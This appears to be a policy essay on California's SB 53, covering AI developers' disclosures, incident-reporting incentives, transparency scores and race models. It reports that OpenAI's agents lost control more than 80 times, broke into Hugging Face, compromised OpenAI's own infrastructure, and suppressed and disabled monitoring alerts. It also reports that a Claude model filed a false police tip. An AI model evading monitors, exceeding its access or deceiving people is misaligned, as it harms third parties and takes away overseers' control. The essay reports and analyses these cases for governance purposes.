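The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 came in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. As Nolan describes it, the framework required extra safeguards at this level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

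OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that this model lacked it. It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led public benchmarks for autonomous work, and that a company should clarify its rules before a release. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

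OpenAI's promise to add certain safeguards if a model reached a certain level was at least specific enough to argue about. But if ambiguity turns out to be a good defense, companies will have a reason to make their promises more ambiguous.

Three months later, OpenAI published a framework separate from the Preparedness Framework, the document in that dispute. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore be harder to enforce under SB 53, though a court might well read the two documents together, since OpenAI says that together they describe its practices. No public evidence shows that the February dispute prompted the change.

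The newer document led to the second allegation. It covers four risks: hacking, weapons such as biological ones, manipulation of people, and loss of control. It defines three tiers of model capability for each risk except manipulation. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the Midas Project's finding that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or Astra, its three major releases since May. OpenAI had instead assessed them under the Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project said has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law, and said it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks.

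The part of the complaint about tiers looks weak, because OpenAI never plainly promised to publish a tier for every model. It uses tiers where practicable and has none for manipulation. OpenAI has a weaker defense on loss of control. It writes in its framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of that risk, and that it documents the results of its assessments in its transparency reports. SB 53 also requires a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk. If OpenAI assessed loss of control, it should have published a summary, and if it made no assessment, it departed from its framework. It could reply that the findings about evading monitors are part of such an assessment under another heading.

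No official finding on either allegation has become public. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. The state's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack concerns different events, and its caption cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes the related charge that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. OpenAI had said that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but according to the complaint, it admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state proves this, most of its evidence will have come from subpoenas, which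 it accuses OpenAI of resisting.

### Scores for openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company discloses its sources of training data or its policy on outside safety researchers. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

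The fall in scores probably exaggerates how much companies cut back on disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new questions, made several old ones stricter, and scored some secretive companies for the first time. Among developers scored in both years, Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six points, which tougher questions could easily explain. OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. A few companies did stop disclosing things they had disclosed before. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't.

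The scores came out in December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, so they are a baseline and can't show what the law achieved. They also don't distinguish careful developers from careless ones, because a company can earn a point by clearly describing a weak safeguard.

Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish evaluations of what their models can do and how dangerous they are, but often leave out the details another laboratory would need to repeat them. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so a reader can't tell whether a good score reflects ability or memorization.

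### New York City's hiring audits

A company can also avoid publishing altogether. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to have the tools audited every year for race and gender bias, post the results, and tell applicants about the tools.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for audit reports and notices. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5 percent, and notices from 13.

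The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Many don't use such tools. For those that do, Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) cites a researcher, Schellmann, who said that a company need not comply if it can claim some human involvement in its hiring. Outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is hiding a bad result. The mandate therefore fails the test, because applicants learn almost nothing from an employer's silence, and the reports that do appear come from employers that had the least reason to avoid publishing.

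Job seekers probably didn't make the law work by avoiding employers with poor audits. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary by one of the study's partners, concluded that applicants can't be expected to find or use the documents. City enforcement doesn't seem to have made the law work either. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state comptroller examined that enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", partly because the responsible department handled complaints badly and reviewed compliance inaccurately.

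California's SB 53 is less open to this kind of avoidance. A developer can't escape it by involving a person in the decision, and it applies to so few companies, all well known, that one official could read everything they publish. Its weak point is what those documents contain.

### Boilerplate that still informs investors

Companies have been writing cautious documents for investors for much longer than they have been writing AI safety disclosures. Since 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission has required most American public companies to list their significant risks in their annual reports. Lawyers draft these lists, companies reuse them each year, and critics complain that they include every conceivable danger. Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence found in *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (2017) that annual reports became longer, more repetitive and more reliant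 on boilerplate between 1996 and 2013.

Researchers have found information in the risk-factor sections that companies must include in their filings. In *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (2014), John Campbell and colleagues found that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them, and that investors adjusted their view of a company's risk in response. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu measured how specific the sections were by counting details such as names, places, dates and amounts of money, and found that the market reacted more strongly to more specific sections.

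Changes in wording may be the most useful part of a disclosure. *Lazy Prices* (2020), by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, compared each company's reports with its earlier ones. Companies that had changed their language later had lower stock returns than those that hadn't, and changes to the risk section were especially informative. Shorting the companies that had changed their language and buying the others would have earned up to 1.88 percent a month more than standard models predict. This profit was available because most investors hadn't noticed the changes, which were public for months before prices reflected them.

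This is fairly encouraging for SB 53, because the law makes large developers publish and justify material changes to their frameworks. A deleted commitment can be informative even if the rest of the document is boilerplate. But the financial studies found their patterns by comparing thousands of companies. Only a handful of developers publish frameworks under SB 53, which is too few to estimate statistically what a softened sentence predicts, so someone has to read the change and ask the company about it.

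Investors also have a legal safeguard against vague disclosures that readers of AI frameworks lack. A company that warns of a risk gets some protection from shareholder lawsuits over its forecasts, but only if the warning is meaningful, and courts often refuse to count boilerplate. SB 53 punishes false statements and broken promises, so developers are safer keeping their frameworks vague.

### What hygiene grades have that AI disclosures lack

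Los Angeles County's restaurant grades are the standard example of a disclosure that changed behavior. In 1998 the county introduced letter grades, based on inspectors' scores, for display in restaurant windows. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that scores rose, customers began to favor cleaner restaurants, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20 percent.

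Later research did not support the health benefit of restaurant hygiene grades. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader, in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California just before the grades began, and that illness then fell by a similar amount in neighboring counties that had not changed their grading. Grades also carry little information when nearly every restaurant gets an A, as Ho found in San Diego in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012).

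Mine safety is a better example. A 2010 law required mining companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports. The same records were already on a government website, but the law put them in front of investors. In *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017), Hans Christensen and colleagues compared those companies' mines with mines whose owners had no such duty. They found that citations fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent relative to the other mines.

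| Mandate | Standard measure | Who checks | Who might act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | Points for listed violations | County inspectors | Diners at the door |
| Mine safety records | Citations for listed violations | Federal inspectors | Investors |
| Securities risk sections | None | Regulators and shareholders' lawyers | Investors |
| New York City hiring audits | Selection rates by race and gender | Paid auditors and a weak city agency | Applicants, who rarely see them |
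| SB 53's public documents | None | Attorney general, without routine inspections | Legislators, journalists and large customers |

California could supply some of what SB 53 lacks by requiring a few common tests and having outside auditors do part of an inspector's job.

The lack of users who can act on the disclosures is a harder problem. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant avoids getting sick there, but someone who stops using a dangerous AI model gets almost no protection, because a catastrophe would hurt people whether or not they were customers. Consumer choice will therefore do little to make developers safer, however clear the disclosure. Disclosures need to be acted on by readers responsible for more than their own safety, such as legislators, insurers or governments buying AI systems.

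### Employees who know the document is false

SB 53 has no inspector, so it depends heavily on employees to expose false statements. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed whistleblower protection to certain safety staff and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

False statements violate SB 53, so even an engineer outside the safety team who knows that a published test result is wrong can report it to the state under California's general whistleblower law.

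The narrow definition does more harm when a company creates a danger without breaking the law. Suppose 20 employees know that a model is much riskier than outsiders realize, though the company has published nothing false. Each has a 5 percent chance of speaking up if protected and a 1 percent chance if not, independently of the others. The chance that at least one speaks up is 64 percent if the law protects all 20, 33 percent if it protects five, and 18 percent if it protects none. Contractors who test models seem to get little protection from either law, although they may know as much as the staff.

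Better whistleblower protection would still not make vague disclosures informative. An employee can expose a company that claims to have run a test it never ran, but if the company wrote only that it tests "as appropriate", the employee has nothing to contradict. Insiders can expose more when a company has made more specific commitments, so lawyers who remove specific promises from a framework also make it harder for colleagues to blow the whistle.

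Nobody outside the government knows yet how often employees have used the new protection. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must produce a yearly anonymized summary of the reports employees make under it.

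## Whether legal liability discourages candid reports

Employees who report a danger at an AI company get some legal protection, but a company that reports on itself gets very little. Its report may prompt an investigation, and anyone who sues can use it as a dated record of what the company knew. A company that fears these consequences enough may prefer to break the law by not reporting.

SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests. This keeps the reports from journalists, but not from the attorney general, who enforces the act. The exemption also isn't a legal privilege, so it doesn't by itself stop a plaintiff from demanding the company's own copy.

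### When silence pays

Let L be the extra liability that a report brings, d the chance that outsiders find out about an incident the company hid, and F the penalty for hiding it. Reporting costs L. Hiding costs nothing if the secret holds and F + L if it doesn't, so silence is cheaper on average when

L > d(F + L).

Suppose a company would owe $5 million in liability if it reported an incident, and the same amount plus a penalty if it hid the incident and was found out. If the chance of discovery is 20 percent, the penalty would have to be $20 million for the expected cost of silence to match the cost of reporting. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. With a $1 million penalty, the company would report only if it put the chance of discovery above 83 percent.

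The table shows the penalty needed to make reporting as cheap as silence.

| Extra liability from a report | 20% chance of discovery | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $4 million | $1 million | $0.25 million |
| $5 million | $20 million | $5 million | $1.25 million |
| $50 million | $200 million | $50 million | $12.5 million |

California's maximum civil penalty is high enough to make reporting cheaper than silence in only two of the nine cases. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold face no civil penalty, so not reporting an incident is cheaper for them whenever it might go undiscovered.

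The formula omits several factors, most of which favor reporting. One is that customers and legislators tend to forgive an accident more easily than a cover-up. In the first example, California's $1 million penalty is enough to make reporting worthwhile if a cover-up would cost the company an extra $19 million in lost business, which is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue.

Employees may also leak an incident. Suppose outsiders would discover it on their own 10 percent of the time, and 20 employees know about it, each with an independent 2 percent chance of telling someone. The chance of discovery rises to about 40 percent, and the penalty needed falls from $20 million to about $7.5 million.

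Whether an incident is discovered depends mostly on whether it has victims. An attack on another company is hard to hide, so d may be close to 1. If an incident never leaves the developer's servers, discovery depends almost entirely on staff. Liability is therefore most likely to suppress reports of near misses inside the company, which outsiders are also least likely to learn about any other way.

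### What followed disclosure in 2026

OpenAI's experience since July looks like a warning to other companies. After it announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, attorneys general from 15 states other than California wrote to the company. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says they demanded that OpenAI preserve all relevant records, protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, and stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show they were safe. California opened its own investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16.

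Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, court orders to change the company's practices, and any profits from the alleged violations. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted as one violation, the penalties would total only about $400,000. It might count violations differently, such as one per misleading statement, but the orders and the profits probably make up most of L.

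*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta also cited two of OpenAI's own publications against the company. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had been transparent and that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

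But OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent in July. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, so Hugging Face already had evidence and was in contact with the company. Under the formula, when discovery is that likely, a company does better to disclose at almost any level of liability. California's suit alleges that OpenAI ran dangerous tests without adequate safeguards and misled the public about them, not that it was wrong to disclose, and the state could have brought much the same case if Hugging Face had traced the attack itself.

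OpenAI also kept publishing after the subpoena arrived, which is mild evidence against deterrence. Continued publication after the state quoted the company's findings in a lawsuit would be stronger evidence, but the state did that less than three weeks ago.

The unpublished incidents are better evidence that companies hold back. Xinhua reports that, by the state's count, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators. Some of the others may have been trivial or still under review, and SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report most of them. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A company that expected a lawsuit might well behave that way, but so far this is only the state's account.

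Four days before California sued, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. They cited cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own acknowledgments that the technology could someday destroy humanity (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Lawyers may now advise executives to say less about such risks. But no incident reporting law required those acknowledgments, and a company that had said less would probably have been sued anyway, since the plaintiffs sued five companies at once.

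Anthropic's slowest disclosure is harder to interpret. In July its Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Anthropic revealed the case in October, and Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fear of liability could explain a delay in reporting a known incident, but not a failure to notice one, unless the company was avoiding looking for it. The public accounts don't show how much of the two months passed before Anthropic noticed the incident. Anthropic did publish the case after California had begun investigating OpenAI, so that investigation didn't deter it from disclosing.

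### The terms OpenAI set for outside investigators

A company can also disclose an incident and then limit what others may examine. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI had planned on two days but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. It gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and computing credits that the researchers valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI also chose which dates they could examine and could redact any non-public information except a high-level description of the terms.

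The agreement excluded the extent of the security compromise, as well as OpenAI's safeguards and response, according to a summary under the same title by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three. It did not cover the unsanctioned message boards that the agents had been using in training since May, or their compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after July 13.

Those exclusions cover what a court would want to know, since California's case depends on whether OpenAI had adequate safeguards and ignored warnings. But the company also had trade secrets to protect. METR attributes several redactions to intellectual property and states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. A company worried only about secrets might still have let the researchers assess its response to the incident, though it might also have feared that the assessment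 would take months while its own investigation was unfinished.

The researchers faced a similar problem. They acknowledged that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this concern affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. The NTSB doesn't have this concern when it investigates a plane crash because it doesn't need an invitation. METR has since called for deeper independent investigations to look for the causes of misbehavior in a model's training and ask whether the developer's remedies address them. The Decoder reports that these investigations could take weeks or months.

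### The incentive not to look

A company can avoid choosing between reporting a risk and hiding it by not looking for the risk. California's quarterly summaries allow this because they cover only the assessments a company chooses to run. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for that assessment, the company has a reason to skip it or do it less rigorously.

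Suppose a check costs $0.3 million and has a 10 percent chance of finding a serious fault. Fixing the fault would save the company $7 million in later losses, including lawsuits. After fixing it, the company reports it or hides it, whichever is cheaper. L is $5 million and d is 20 percent, as before.

| Rule | Cheaper choice after finding a fault | Average value of the check to the company | What the company does |
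|---|---|---|---|
| No reporting duty | Hide it, at a cost of $1 million | +$0.3 million | Checks, fixes, tells nobody |
| Duty with a $1 million penalty | Hide it, at $1.2 million | +$0.28 million | Checks, fixes, tells nobody |
| Duty with a $25 million penalty | Report it, at $5 million | −$0.1 million | Doesn't check |
| Duty with a $1 million penalty, and liability of only $1 million for those who report | Report it, at $1 million | +$0.3 million | Checks, fixes, reports |

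Raising the penalty for concealment backfires in this case. The $25 million penalty would make the company report any fault it found, so it stops checking for faults, and the fault stays in the model. That is worse than having no law. A company that cares about safety for its own sake would run the check anyway, but the mandate would still make doing so more expensive.

One possible solution is to require companies to assess the risks. LawAI proposes replacing California's summaries with quarterly reports on every category of catastrophic risk and on automated AI research, whether or not the company had chosen to assess them. Its proposal would also require developers to keep evidence of an incident for five years and let the state compel records and testimony. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's argument that reports at regular intervals give companies less reason to rush an assessment before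 a release.

Europe's Code of Practice relies more on record-keeping. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that developers who sign the code must track and document relevant information before an incident occurs, because evidence from that period is easily lost or overwritten. These records make it harder for a company to claim it didn't know about an event they document.

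Ordinary liability also discourages deliberate ignorance to some extent. California faults OpenAI for ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped, so a company can also be sued for not looking. But such lawsuits usually come only after someone else has discovered the damage.

### Reporting as a legal defense

Some supporters of reporting think L is small or even negative. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, told Bloomberg Government that a well-designed reporting system reduces litigation risk. A company that gets sued has to show it acted reasonably, and one that reported incidents, studied those of others and made improvements has documents to prove it. In the same article, Adam Thierer warned that reporting could lead to litigation, and that a proposal with that effect would be unlikely to succeed.

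Both views can be right, but about different companies. A record of reported faults helps a developer's defense if it fixed them, but helps the plaintiff if it reported the same fault three times and released the next model unchanged. The Michigan hospitals that admitted errors without facing more claims also investigated them and paid compensation. If liability works this way, it mainly discourages reports from careless developers, whose incidents the government has most reason to know about.

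A mandate can also reduce the disadvantage of candor by requiring it of every company. Arnold and Llerena point out that when reporting is voluntary, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. Pusateri's complaint that California singled out OpenAI would be weaker if the state had comparable reports from every developer.

### Protecting those who report

Lawmakers can make reporting cheaper or hiding more expensive. The main proposals work on different parts of the formula:

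| Remedy | Effect | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A report isn't an admission of fault | Lowers L a little | The facts in the report can still help prove fault |
| Confidentiality | Lowers the cost in reputation and trade secrets | Other developers may not learn of the fault |
| Privilege | Keeps the report out of private lawsuits | Victims may struggle to prove what happened |
| Immunity for prompt reports | Can remove most of L | Weakens the incentive to prevent incidents |
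| Larger penalties for concealment | Raises F | Can discourage companies from looking |

The European Commission has adopted the mildest of these, which is that a serious-incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this to Europe's data breach rules, under which notifying the authorities doesn't automatically lead to sanctions. It is not yet known whether the principle will hold in practice. Companies also have more to worry about with European reports than with Californian ones, because European reports must eventually include the chain of events, a root-cause analysis, and any connected patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. Explaining a failure well enough for regulators to learn from it also makes a report more useful to a plaintiff.

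LawAI suggests that the EU could go further and protect reporters from sanctions, as aviation does. A softer version would need only new guidance, in which the AI Office could say that it will presume developers who report all their incidents are acting in good faith, and will focus on monitoring rather than punishing them.

American cybersecurity law has a more complete model. Once its rules take effect, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require companies that run critical infrastructure to report major cyberattacks to the federal cybersecurity agency within 72 hours. Nobody may sue a company for submitting the report, and courts may not admit it as evidence. Regulators generally may not base an enforcement action on information they obtained only from the report. These protections do not cover the company's ordinary business records. If a company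 fails to report, the agency can subpoena the information and pass it to regulators or prosecutors.

The protection therefore goes only to companies that report their incidents, as in the last row of the table on checks. In that row, reporting costs $1 million and hiding has an expected cost of 0.2 × ($1 million + $5 million) = $1.2 million, so the company reports even with California's low penalty. Nobody knows yet how well this works in practice, because the definition of a reportable incident is still unsettled.

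The act is also an easier bargain than an AI version would be, because the company that reports under it is normally the victim of the attack. In July, the victim was Hugging Face, and OpenAI's agents carried out the attack.

### Why a company isn't a pilot

Unlike a pilot, who shares the danger and rarely stands to profit from a violation, an AI developer can profit from releasing a model sooner, and much of the harm from its mistakes falls on other people.

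Suppose a developer expects one incident a year, at $10 million in liability each, and could prevent half of them with a safer test environment that costs $3 million a year. The environment would reduce its expected liability by $5 million a year, so the developer would buy it. If the state granted full immunity for reported incidents, the environment would save the developer nothing, and the developer wouldn't buy it. The state would receive an honest report of every incident, but there would be twice as many incidents as under liability.

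The conditions on pilots' immunity would help, but they are poorly suited to companies. A company with more than 80 losses of control would almost immediately use up an allowance of one violation every five years. California would also dispute that an incident was inadvertent if the developer had switched off the model's safeguards before the test.

A narrower protection seems easier to justify. A state could keep the report itself out of court and waive its own penalty for late or missing reports if the company corrected the failure promptly. Victims could still sue, and the attorney general could still seek changes in how the company runs its tests. Hugging Face could still rely on its own logs. Some of L would remain, so some companies would still prefer not to report.

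Even this protection might reduce what the public learns. California quoted findings that OpenAI had chosen to publish. A privilege for confidential reports wouldn't cover published findings, so a company would have a reason to report to the state without publishing.

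## Whether disclosing capabilities speeds a race or spreads dangerous knowledge

It would be better if companies disclosed some kinds of information only to the state, because even an accurate public disclosure can do harm. Someone might use it to build a weapon or break into a computer system. A rival developer might also learn from it how close the competition is, and skip safety work to get ahead.

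### Which parts of a disclosure are hazardous

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defined an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. He sorted hazards partly by what spreads. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. For example, once physicists knew that fission might power a bomb, they had a reason to work on one. An attention hazard arises when someone points out the dangerous item among many already public.

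AI safety disclosures can contain all three:

| Part of a disclosure | Hazard | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers from a weapons test | Data | Anyone attempting the same task |
| How a safeguard failed, before the fix | Data | Users trying to get around it |
| The stage of an attack where the model helped most | Attention | Criminals deciding where to use it |
| The fact that a model passed a danger threshold | Idea | Attackers and rival developers |
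| Who may approve a release | None | Nobody |

Data hazards are the easiest to remove. A developer can report that a model gave expert-level help in a virology test without publishing the answers, and the omission takes away almost nothing a legislator needs. Unlike biological methods, software details become safer to disclose over time, because a flaw is of little use to attackers once everyone has fixed it.

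Idea hazards are harder to deal with because the conclusion itself is dangerous. OpenAI stated that Astra can find and exploit unknown software flaws. Policymakers need to know this more than anything else in the disclosure, but attackers also learn from it that Astra is worth trying. OpenAI was releasing the model, so attackers would soon have found out anyway. If a developer said the same about an unreleased model, attackers and spies would learn which model to steal.

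SB 53 allows redactions to protect public safety and national security as well as trade secrets. The Office of Emergency Services must weigh similar risks before it passes on an incident report, and must leave information that poses them out of its yearly summaries. In Europe, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to keep what they receive confidential. The Code of Practice also lets developers remove from their public summaries anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information.

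These rules deal fairly well with weapons recipes. Their weakness is that the company chooses what to redact and may remove information whose only danger is that it helps competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to list the important evidence it couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't judge whether it supports METR's conclusions.

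### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

Anthropic made those redactions because rivals might otherwise learn how to go faster. Rivals might also become more reckless if they learn who is ahead, even if they learn nothing about methods. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this.

In this model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that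 is best for it, given what the others do.

Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2.

1. Suppose neither team knows any capability, even its own. If a team gives up a small amount of safety ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/2, but its expected loss from disasters also rises by ε/2. It can't gain, so both teams stay completely safe.
2. Now suppose each team knows only its own capability. The best choice is s = c/2, so a team with a capability of 1.5 accepts a 25 percent chance of disaster if it wins. Weaker teams accept more. On average, the danger is 33 percent.
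3. Finally, suppose both teams know both capabilities, and the gap between them is Δ. The trailing team can overtake only by setting its safety below the leader's by more than Δ. The leader therefore sets s = Δ, because its rival would then have to abandon safety altogether just to draw level. If the gap is 1 or more, the leader can afford complete safety. The average danger is 42 percent.

In the third case, the risk the leader accepts depends only on the gap between its capability and its rival's. A leader at 1.5 with a rival at 0.5 takes no risk, whereas it would have accepted a 25 percent risk without knowing about the rival. With a rival at 1.4, it accepts a 90 percent risk. Three-quarters of the time the gap is less than 1, so on balance, learning the rival's capability increases the risk. When teams know only their own capability, only a weak team takes very high risks, and it wins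 only if its rival is weak too.

The result reverses with other settings:

| Setting for two teams | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the second row, every team's capability is small compared with what it can gain by cutting corners, so teams that know only their own capability take large risks. But the teams are also less hostile to each other, so one that can see it is behind will let the leader win rather than risk a disaster. Even a modest gap therefore lets the leader be more careful.

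Publishing a capability score moves developers from the middle column to the last one. A duty to test may also move them out of the first column, even if the results stay confidential, because a company learns its own capability by testing its model. Armstrong and his colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to the first column, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers in 2026 know much more about this, so a duty to test would remove less ignorance now than it would have then.

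### When openness makes the race safer

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Their model has two states racing for a military technology. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

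Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows it approaches the 2013 model.

| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | With a lead of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 52% | 62% |
| m = 6 | 65% | 95% |
| m = 20 | 88% | Over 99.9% |

In their main example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, knowing each other's capabilities makes the race more dangerous if m is above 6 and less dangerous if it is below 6. When m is low, a small lead barely improves a state's chances, so two states that discover they are level have little reason to cut corners. As m falls, the bad effect of openness therefore fades before the good effect does. Even above 6, the harm can be slight. For these settings, the 2013 formulas, which describe the extreme where the better score always wins, put the danger at about 49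 percent with or without publication.

Emery-Xu and his colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the technology is a new version of an existing one, because developers know how effort turns into results. Large language models fit that description. But a developer whose AI leads for a few months doesn't win for good, so the current competition is less decisive than the race Emery-Xu and his colleagues modeled. If AI began to improve itself quickly, a small lead might become permanent.

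This is awkward for the AI Futures Project, which wants the most transparency but also expects that kind of self-improvement, which would make publishing capabilities most dangerous. It would presumably answer that transparency should come as part of an enforced agreement to slow down, which neither race model includes. Someone who expects slower progress can worry less about published scores but also has less reason to demand them.

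### Missiles, satellites and a secret bomb

Ignorance of a rival's capabilities has made some races worse. In 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to close this "missile gap". When American officials learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 such missiles to the Soviet Union's four.

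Accurate figures on Soviet missiles in 1957 might have prevented the American rush to build more. Correcting the figures later didn't end it. The United States already had factories, budgets and a strategy built around missiles, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000 of them. Disclosing AI capabilities may likewise do little to slow a race if companies have already committed their money.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also give examples of the opposite effect. The public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed Americans that a rival was slightly ahead, and the government revived a satellite program it had neglected. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990, and its rivals, who didn't know how far behind they were, didn't start their own programs. Because these cases were chosen to illustrate a theory, they can't show which effect is more common. They do suggest that the effect of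 disclosure depends on what a rival would believe without it, since the truth can calm rivals who already fear the worst.

### Information that destroys an agreement

Free information can't hurt a single rational decision-maker on average, but in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971), the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that public information can leave everyone worse off. In the usual insurance example, one of two farmers will harvest $100 of crops and the other nothing, and neither knows which. If each farmer's satisfaction is the square root of their income, agreeing to split the harvest equally gives each √50, or about 7.1. If a perfect forecast comes out before they agree, the lucky farmer refuses to share, so one gets 10 and the other 0, an average of 5. The average falls because the forecast removes the chance to insure without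 adding any crops.

Publishing capability scores could also prevent an agreement between developers. Two companies that don't know which of them is ahead might both accept a rule that the leader must wait for its safety research to catch up. Once published scores show which company is ahead, that company has less reason to accept the rule. On this argument, developers should agree on the rule before they publish their scores.

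On the other hand, nobody can enforce a limit on something they can't measure, and some agreements depend on rivals knowing how far apart they are. *The IAEA Solution* analyzes a pact in which the trailing party gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap. Companies that misjudge the gap could turn down a deal that would have worked.

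### What rivals did with the 2026 figures

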